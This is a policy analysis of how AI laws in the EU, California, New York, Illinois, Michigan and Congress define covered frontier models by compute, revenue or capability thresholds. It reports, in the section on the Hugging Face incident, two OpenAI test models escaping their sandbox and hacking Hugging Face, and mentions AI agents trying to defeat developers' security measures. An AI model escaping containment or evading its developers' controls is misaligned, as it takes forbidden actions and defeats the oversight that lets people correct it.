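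According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these parts of the Act, has received information from providers and discussed compliance with them since 2025. The Office prefers these discussions to using its formal powers, which it keeps in reserve. But outsiders cannot tell how many models providers have notified, and a provider with a doubtful case has no published decision showing how strong an argument must be to defeat the presumption.

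The Commission's public activity has concerned what companies do once the law covers them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after a series of incidents with AI agents, the Commission's spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

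Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, with supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including their use of compute. Because the presumption depends on such declarations, a provider that puts its total at 9 × 10^24 has nothing to notify to the Commission, which may never see the calculation.

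## California's SB 53: a fixed number and criteria for revising it

California's SB 53 covers developers whose models pass 10^26 operations. Only the legislature can change that figure, and regulators cannot designate models below it, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold by delegated act and designate models that fall below it. The California legislature expected the figure to become outdated, so it also listed criteria for a good definition and required a state agency to review the definition against them every year.

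Governor Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general-purpose use and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences therefore falls outside the law, however large it is, and SB 53 has no separate, lower threshold for biological models like the one in the executive order.

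Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a "frontier developer". The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Legislators knew that the number could miss dangerous models. One of the law's findings is that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. A frontier developer may report safety incidents involving its smaller models but does not have to. A company with only smaller models has no duties as a developer under the law.

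### What counts toward 10^26

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had left unclear whether the two amounts should be added together.

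The definition also does not mention synthetic data, abandoned training runs or the larger model from which a developer distils a smaller one. The word "include" suggests that its list is incomplete, but the definition does not say how to decide what else counts. Suppose a company uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and 5 × 10^24 to generate private training text. The total is 9.8 × 10^25 without the synthetic text and 1.03 × 10^26 with it, so the model exceeds the 10^26 threshold only if the text counts. It would count under the European Commission's guidelines, but a Californian court would have only the word "include" to interpret.

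Read literally, the definitions can also cover a model but neither of the companies that made it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.01 × 10^26, exceeds the threshold, so the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if its own compute meets the threshold, and neither company's does.

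A similar problem arises during training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. If a run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations goes wrong after 8 × 10^25, lawyers could argue about whether the unfinished model is a frontier model yet. The answer matters because developers only have to report incidents that involve frontier models.

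### What a good definition should do

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own IT projects, to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the law's definitions. According to the codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the goal is for the definition of "frontier model" to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must also take into account a list of factors, including three properties that make a definition easy to use. The goal and these properties correspond closely to ideas from the theory of rules and standards.

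| What the department must consider | Related idea |
|---|---|
| Whether people can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, and how early | Legal certainty |
| How complex it is to determine coverage | Diver's accessibility; the cost of a determination, c |
| Whether anyone besides the developer can verify coverage | Administrability; the private information that Kotowski and colleagues studied |
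| Whether the definition applies to models at the frontier | Diver's congruence; the expected loss from misclassification, e |

A developer needs to know early whether the law applies, as the factory owner with the solvent did, because if it finds out only after training, it has already made its decisions about security and testing. Simplicity mostly helps the many developers that are far from the frontier and want to confirm this without hiring a lawyer.

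Compliance with a simple rule can still be hard to verify. A speed limit of 55 would be just as simple if only the driver could measure the car's speed, but police would have to take the driver's word for it. Compute thresholds have this weakness because the developer usually holds the records.

Tracking the frontier means selecting models by how they compare with others, which is only an indirect measure of danger, because a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any safer. The legislature's findings explain the choice, since they say it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Because the largest training runs keep growing, this goal alone is a reason to raise the number regularly.

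The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes. A shared definition lets a developer determine its status once instead of once per jurisdiction. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that compliance will become harder if five or ten more states write their own definitions. But alignment can conflict with tracking the frontier. If Congress adopted 10^25, aligning with it would mean lowering California's threshold, while the growth of training runs would be a reason to raise it. The department would have to decide which change better served the law's purposes.

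### Three tests compared

The criteria also conflict when applied to different kinds of coverage tests. The table compares a compute threshold with a capability test and a spending test.

| Criterion | Compute threshold | Capability test | Spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers know their status before training | Yes, from the plan for the run | Only as a forecast | Usually, from the budget |
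| Simple to determine | Mostly, given clear counting rules | No | Mostly, given clear accounting rules |
| Outsiders can verify it | Only with the developer's records | Yes, with access to the model | Only with the developer's accounts |
| Tracks the frontier | Only with frequent revision | Yes, if it compares models with the current best | Only with revision, but probably less often |

It can be hard to verify how much computation a training run used. In a hypothetical case, a company uses 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. An outsider who knows this can calculate that the run took at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations. But chips never run at peak speed for a whole run. If they averaged 40 per cent of it, the total was 1.04 × 10^26, and if they averaged 35 per cent, it was 9.1 × 10^25. Only the company knows which figure is right, so an outsider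 cannot tell whether the run exceeded 10^26 operations, the threshold above which SB 53 applies.

A spending test has a different problem with the same run, because the result depends on the price of chip time. The run takes 72 million chip-hours, which cost $144 million at $2 an hour and $90 million at $1.25, so a $100 million threshold would cover it only at the higher price. If the company owns its chips, someone also has to decide what an hour of their use costs. SB 1047 dealt with this by using average cloud prices. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it left the calculation, at least for fine-tuning, to the developer's reasonable assessment, which put a small standard inside the rule.

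Michigan's House Bill 4668 avoids part of the problem by using past spending. According to the Reason Foundation, the bill has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, if one of its models cost at least $5 million. A company can check last year's accounts before it starts a new training run. However, a well-funded newcomer could train its first large model before it had a year of spending to count.

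A spending threshold should also go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and the price of an operation halves each year, the cost of the largest run grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. After two years, a compute threshold that once matched the largest run would be about 1/21 of the new largest run's compute, and a spending threshold would be about 1/5 of its cost.

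A capability test tracks frontier models most closely, and California's advisers had wanted something like it. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 was meant to put their recommendations into law. According to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the experts considered fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad, and preferred to weigh a model's capabilities, who has access to it, where people use it and how it behaves in adversarial tests. Under that approach, a small model that helped design malware would receive scrutiny, while a large one that only analysed business data might not.

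Such a test is complicated to apply and makes it hard for developers to know before training whether they will be covered, for the reasons critics gave against SB 1047's performance clause. Its drafters would also have to choose between a fixed level of capability, as in that clause, and one that rises with the most advanced models, as in the EU's AI Act. Developers can predict a fixed level more easily.

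A capability test can be easier to verify than the other two, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test without seeing the developer's records. But the developer controls that access before release, and two teams with different tools may reach different conclusions. SB 813, a California law of September 2026, may help by setting up a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models. These organisations could presumably check training records too, which would make a compute threshold easier to verify.

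Section 22757.14 assigns no weights to these criteria, so the procedure for revising the rule is itself close to a standard. A department that weighted them equally would probably keep a compute threshold, since two of the three practical criteria favour it over a capability test, and then debate what the number should be.

### Recommendations without the power to act

The department can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to enact it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators replaced this power with the annual report, again to address opponents' concerns. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as the law's response to "scope creep", the tendency of a fixed threshold to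 cover more developers as computing improves. But the review can't stop this unless the legislature acts on it.

The department's research saves legislators some of the work of revising the number, but they still have to negotiate, and companies near the threshold will lobby them. A hypothetical example shows how the difficulty of revising affects the best time to do it. Suppose a number causes no loss in its first year, a loss of 10 in its second, 20 in its third and so on, as it drifts away from the right value. Revising it costs 15 through an agency and 100 through a new statute.

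| Years between revisions | Average yearly cost with an agency | Average yearly cost with a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 100 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 55 |
| 3 | 15 | 43 |
| 4 | 19 | 40 |
| 5 | 23 | 40 |

The best interval for revising the number is two years for an agency and four or five years for a legislature, even though the number does more damage during the longer wait. If the department's report saved legislators 20 of the 100, their best interval would still be four years. At Epoch AI's growth rate, the largest training runs would be about 450 times bigger after four years.

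Legislation also takes time even after everyone agrees it is necessary. Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. If an amendment took as long, a number recommended in January 2027 would apply from January 2028, after another year of growth.

As under the executive order, covering too many developers does fairly little harm, because most of them would only have to publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents. Missing dangerous models is the more serious error, especially since the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

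Legislators had a reason to keep control of the threshold, since opponents of SB 1047 had complained about giving a regulator too much discretion. Companies can also plan more easily around a number that only a statute can change. But a fixed number works against the goal in section 22757.14, because the frontier advances every year and the legislature probably will not amend the statute that often.

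### The reviews of 2026

The California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026. Its first report is due on 1 January 2027. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed by August, and the department did not appear to have published the report as of early December.

The Government Operations Agency, which would have reset the compute figures each year under SB 1047, conducted a separate review. Newsom commissioned it in September 2026 through *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had tried to defeat their developers' security measures. The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

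In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom's office lists recommendations that include state-set safety requirements, independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. They do not include a new compute threshold.

The proposals nevertheless reopen the question of which companies are covered. The governor's office says the state's requirements should apply to "all AI companies", but it also describes the plan as oversight of powerful models. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would include a three-person firm with a small chatbot, and the 10^26 threshold would be irrelevant to these requirements. If legislators mean only powerful models, they will need a test for those, and the existing threshold is the obvious candidate. They may have to decide soon,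 because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's report is due the same month.

### The Hugging Face incident

The incident that most exposed the limits of SB 53 happened in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, though SB 53 did not require it to.

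An Anthropic researcher has blamed the compute threshold, saying a state review found that relying on 10^26 operations alone left incidents like this one out of scope. The text of SB 53 only partly supports this explanation. If the two models had been below the threshold, the law would have encouraged OpenAI to report the incident but not required it. Even above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it met the law's separate, narrow definition of a "critical safety incident".

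That term covers four kinds of event:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

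Nobody appears to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face hack, and there is no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion. The fourth category, which concerns deception, comes closest to covering the hack, but a model can break out of a sandbox without deceiving anyone, and the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. An earlier version of the bill might have covered the hack, because legislators later narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm.

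The state may have added to the confusion by saying that the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold" (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This probably refers to the definition of a critical safety incident, but in a debate about compute, readers could easily take "threshold" to mean 10^26. Pho also reports Wiener's view that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. That bill had the same compute threshold plus a cost condition, so preferring it is hardly an argument for a lower number.

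The incident is therefore a clear case of under-inclusion, but mainly in the reporting duty. As a remedy, OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt. Legislators would still have to lower the compute threshold to cover the same attack by a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

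## New York and Illinois: converging on California's definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The act used the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, but added a cost condition and a separate provision for models that developers derive from larger ones. Nine months later New York replaced these provisions with California's wording, and Illinois adopted that wording in July 2026.

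The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined two kinds of "frontier model":

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million
- a model produced by "knowledge distillation" from a model of that size and cost, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million

The final version of SB 1047 had the same combination of 10^26 operations and $100 million. The distillation clause was new, and in *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a supporter of the New York bill called it the biggest difference from earlier bills of this type.

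### Models made from larger models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that today it often means prompting one language model to write training data for another. AI companies routinely distil their own best models because small models are cheaper to run. Google, for example, makes its Gemini Flash models this way.

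Distillation is a problem for a compute threshold because the student model needs little training compute of its own. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 4 × 10^26 operations and uses it to train a student with 150 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training the student takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 covers only the teacher, even though the student may be able to do most of what the teacher can. Students vary in how much ability they inherit, and Toner points out that distillation is only one part of training and cannot copy a model wholesale.

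New York's drafters used distillation from a larger model as a second proxy for capability, but they could not make the test purely factual. The Act defined distillation as any "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". That last phrase is a standard, and it raises the same difficulties as SB 1047's performance clause.

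The rest of the definition left gaps. Supervised learning means training on examples with known answers, so a company that used the teacher model only to score the student model's attempts could argue that the clause did not apply. The clause also did not cover a student as large as its teacher or a model distilled from another distilled model.

The $5 million minimum excluded small projects. If 10^26 operations cost $50 million, $5 million would pay for 10^25. The student model in the example would cost $9 million to train and fall under the law, while one with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $600,000 and be exempt. Like SB 1047's cost condition, this minimum would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

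The clause would also have done little about companies that distil a rival's model. The Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company that made only distilled models costing $6 million each would have had to train 17 of them before the duties applied. The clause therefore mattered mainly for companies that the law already covered because of their larger models. It was still useful for regulating them, because a company can keep its largest model for internal use and release only a distilled version.

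### Why New York changed its definition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

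City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won several changes to the duties, such as requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. They had also wanted to select companies by computing cost, which would have covered more Chinese developers and also well-funded startups with little revenue, but the compromise used California's revenue test. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect in January 2027.

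The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no cost condition or distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the act's definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's.

Hochul wanted a common benchmark for the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment for a similar reason. Its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) said that following California would reduce "patchwork policy" and make expectations clearer for companies that operate across state lines.

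In an interview before RAISE passed, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, Bores recalled copying a California provision exactly for an earlier bill, which limited employers' claims to what their workers invent in their own time. Technology companies supported that bill even though it restricted them, because it would create no additional work for them.

Neither Hochul nor the sponsors appear to have explained why the distillation clause in particular was removed. Her complaint about specificity could certainly apply to the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the most likely explanation is that she started from California's text, which had no such clause.

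Some derived models probably remain covered. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to shrink a model, including quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. Both alter an existing model, so the compute used to train the original should still count. Distillation usually trains a separate model, whose compute count probably starts at zero. A New York court would have an extra reason to treat distilled models this way, because the legislature repealed a distillation clause.

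### Illinois follows

Illinois legislators had other definitions to consider. One bill published by the Illinois General Assembly would have covered any model that used more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million. Another, SB 3312, would have directed a state department to review the definitions and recommend updates, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*. The Senate sent SB 3312 back to committee in May 2026.

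Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July. The Act defines a frontier model the same way as the California and New York laws, and uses the same $500 million revenue test for large developers.

Law firms described the result differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging "common state-level regulatory model", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because the states share a coverage test but impose different duties. For instance, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Coverage also differs slightly, since New York exempts academic research at accredited universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California has no such exemption.

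### Michigan's spending test

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), introduced in June, sets thresholds only for a company's spending: at least $100 million on computing in the past 12 months, and at least $5 million on one model. The bill values the computing at market prices for cloud services.

The duties then extend to all the company's foundation models, including small ones. Its published safety protocol must explain how the company excludes models that pose little risk, and an outside auditor must check every year whether the company followed the protocol. The bill can therefore cover a distilled model without defining distillation. It still would not cover a company that spent only $6 million distilling a rival's model. A large developer could also escape the bill's duties by spending less for a year, even if people were still using its older models.

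The table applies the three approaches to five invented models. One company, with revenue above $500 million, trains all of them in the same year, at a cost of $50 million per 10^26 operations.

| Model | Operations | Computing cost | RAISE as passed in 2025 | California's definition, now also used in New York and Illinois | Michigan's HB 4668 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose teacher | 4 × 10^26 | $200 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |
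| Student with similar capabilities | 1.8 × 10^25 | $9 million | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Smaller student | 1.2 × 10^24 | $0.6 million | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Cheaper general-purpose model | 1.5 × 10^26 | $75 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Model trained only on protein sequences | 3 × 10^26 | $150 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

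New York's amendments extended coverage to the $75 million model but removed the larger student model and the protein model. Michigan's bill covers the most models here but relies on the company to identify which ones deserve attention. It was still in committee in March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 4668*.

### What a copied rule saves

In the cost model, copying removes most of F, the fixed cost of writing a rule. Suppose that copying California's rule costs New York 10, while writing a more accurate one costs 100 and cuts the expected misclassification loss per determination from 2 to 1. New York would then recover the extra 90 after 90 determinations. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores for The Cognitive Revolution, expected the original RAISE Act to apply to about ten companies. Even if 15 companies each make one determination a year, recovering the cost takes six years, and by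 then the rule may well be out of date.

This result depends heavily on the size of the loss from an error. If the copied rule misses a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, that loss could outweigh everything the state saved on drafting.

Sharing a definition also saves companies work, because they make one determination instead of three. The saving is fairly small for a compute threshold, since a company that has counted its operations for California can compare the total with another state's number in seconds. The distillation clause would have required more work, but only from a few companies with good records of how they trained their own models. Companies would save much more work if the states also agreed on duties such as audits and incident reports, which still differ.

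A shared definition also lets one state draw on another's interpretation of it. SB 53 does not settle whether computation spent on synthetic training data counts toward 10^26. If a California court decides the question, judges in New York and Illinois can follow its reasoning, although they do not have to. New York may decide first, because its new AI office can make rules to implement the Act. Cooley notes that California's law contains no comparable power. But if the office and a California court reached opposite conclusions, the same model could be above 10^26 in one state and below it in the other, despite the shared definition.

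### What it copies and what it leaves out

California's SB 53 can cover a model trained by two companies without covering either company, if each used less than 10^26 operations. New York copied the flawed wording that allows this, and Illinois's slightly shorter version seems to have the same effect.

Different definitions would have offered some protection against such errors. A company that operates nationwide has to comply with any state law that covers its model, so a model would only have to meet one of three different tests to be regulated. New York's original law would have covered some distilled models that California's missed. With identical tests, a dangerous model missed by one state's law is missed by all three. However, each additional test also makes it more likely that a harmless model will be covered by mistake.

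New York's office must report every year from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do so from 2029. Both reports must include any recommended updates to the law, but neither statute copies California's criteria for reviewing the definition or describes what a good definition should achieve. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* had warned that legislators would probably leave out ways of updating the law unless someone championed them. California did adopt a detailed review, but no agency in the three states has express power to change the definition's numeric threshold.

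Keeping the definitions uniform would therefore require three legislatures to act. If each had an even chance of passing an amendment in any year, independently of the others, a single legislature would take two years on average, and the slowest of the three would take just over three years. Companies would face different definitions in the meantime, which gives each state a reason to wait for another to act first. The delay could be shorter if later states copied the first amendment, since they would again have a finished text to adopt.

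The case for uniformity seems stronger for the number itself. Nobody has shown that 10^26 is exactly right, so a state that chose 2 × 10^26 would make companies check another figure without clearly improving accuracy. There was a better case for keeping the distillation clause, because it addressed a known way the number fails. Removing it saved a few large companies a modest amount of work. If New York had kept the clause, perhaps with a clearer test than "similar" capabilities, Illinois could have copied that version instead.

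The Center for Data Innovation is mainly concerned with accuracy, but it also warns that the legal definitions may diverge further over time. It wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a single definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Companies would then have one definition to follow, and one agency could correct it, but companies could no longer be sure before training a model whether the definition would cover them.

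## Congress in 2026: whether to draw the line at 10^25 or 10^26

In 2026 members of Congress began drafting a federal definition, which could replace the states' definitions or exist alongside them. The first bipartisan bill used California's figure of 10^26 operations. Anthropic has asked for 10^25, combined with a test of the developer's size. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that 10^25 is far below what the leading models use and would burden much smaller companies.

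### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly for the federal government. The framework proposes a law covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train. To be covered, a developer would also have to either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, a figure that would rise with inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

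The company bases these conditions on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but it gives no measurements to support 10^25. It adds that this amount may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point, though it warned that the law might miss some powerful models. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, also from 2025, gave annual revenue of about $100 million as one example of a cutoff for company size. In the framework, Anthropic lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and raised the revenue figure to about $500 million. It now wants the law to cover models trained with less compute at large companies, but exempt more small companies.

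In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, saying that the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. Cimino also defended the draft's "risk threshold", which he said came from California law. The risk threshold is the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, and is unrelated to the number of operations.

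### Sacks's objection

The day after the leak, Sacks wrote in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

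A threshold set at a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs will cover many models that are not the most advanced. Whether it covers many small companies depends on the other condition. The table applies three tests to five hypothetical developers.

| Developer | Largest model | AI revenue | AI research spending | 10^26 alone | 10^25 alone | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
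| Leading laboratory | 10^27 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient rival | 6 × 10^25 | $900 million | $700 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Rich laboratory with no product | 4 × 10^25 | None | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $40 million | $60 million | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small company with one very large model | 2 × 10^26 | $10 million | $80 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

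Sacks's complaint applies to a 10^25 threshold used alone. Under the framework, the start-up has no duties until it grows much larger, however many operations it uses. The framework also covers the rich laboratory with no product, which New York's sponsors had wanted to reach and a revenue test misses. Its weakness, shown in the table's last row, is that a small company can train a larger model than most of its competitors and have no duties to the public.

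Sacks's argument is stronger if "eventually" means a time when many more companies are large. Training a model with 10^25 operations is already fairly cheap. Jack Clark's rough figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations in 2024 implies about $7 million for 10^25. If the price of an operation has halved each year since, the same run now costs less than $2 million. The compute condition would then exclude few companies with $500 million in revenue that wanted to train their own models, so the law would in practice select companies by revenue.

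The framework could also be read broadly, because it does not explain how to count operations when a company builds on someone else's model. Suppose a software company that earns $600 million a year from AI products takes an open-weight model that another developer trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^23. If the original training counts, the software company develops models above the threshold, even though its own training used only a hundredth of the required amount. This reading would bring in large companies that only adapt other people's models, which comes much closer to what Sacks described. Congress could prevent it with a sentence on fine-tuning, as the European Commission did with its one-third limit.

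His point about cost is also fair for the smallest companies the law would cover. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, and 0.05 per cent for one earning $10 billion. A gradual scale of duties would ease this problem more directly than a higher threshold, because the number of operations is a poor guide to what a company can afford.

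### What each side has to gain

Both sides have money at stake. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology start-ups. According to EconoTimes, he has also argued that smaller, focused models put pressure on the companies that sell access to large closed ones. Anthropic is one of those companies, and a threshold of 10^25 would cover some competitors that 10^26 would leave out. Anthropic already publishes safety frameworks and model reports, so a law requiring them would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that doesn't publish them.

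But a company that mainly wanted to burden start-ups would probably not have exempted every developer with less than $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending. Anthropic's lower threshold would also cover more of its own models.

Other critics suspect Anthropic of asking for too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it reflected the company's business interests. This criticism could hold even if the draft's coverage test is wide, because a law can cover many models and require little of their developers. The operations threshold is therefore a poor guide to which proposal is stricter.

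### What the federal drafts would cover

The Great American AI Act came first, as a discussion draft. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it resulted from months of negotiation between Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had long looked for a Democratic partner on a bill to override state AI laws. Its definition of a frontier model largely follows the states', but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft adds a revenue threshold for "frontier developers". In California, revenue only determines whether the heavier duties apply. Because the draft also applies a revenue condition to the basic category, the small company in the last row of the table could escape the federal law altogether.

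Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in all. As introduced, the bill set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and would let an agency change that figure by rule, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Duties would increase with the developer's size.

This arrangement is closer to the EU's than to California's. A federal agency could respond to a year of growth in training runs without a new statute from Congress. In the earlier cost example, that made revision worthwhile every two years instead of every four or five. The initial threshold would also matter less if the agency used its power to revise it, but agencies don't always do so. The Commerce Department kept 10^26 in its 2024 proposal, and the European Commission had still not changed 10^25 by the summer of 2026.

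Anthropic is less definite about delegation. It wants an agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and others. That review might produce a new threshold, or only a recommendation like the one California's Department of Technology must write. Anthropic also suggests that agency rulemaking could play a broader role in keeping guidance current, with procedural and judicial safeguards against too much discretion.

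Mistakes about coverage will matter more as the duties grow. Biden's order only required reports, but the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all give a regulator power to block dangerous models. A developer just above the threshold would therefore risk delay as well as paperwork, and a dangerous model just below it would escape a much stronger safeguard.

### How many models each number covers

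Two forecasts from 2025 help test the claim that the lower threshold would cover too much. Epoch AI extended past trends in the size of the largest training runs and in how far other notable models fall below them, and projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026, roughly 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning estimated the total computing power developers would have for training, then used past patterns to divide it among models of different sizes. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They gave each range a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

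The forecasts roughly agree. If Epoch AI's count grows by the same percentage each year from 30 in 2027 to 200 in 2030, it reaches about 56 in 2028, which is towards the lower end of Kumar and Manning's range.

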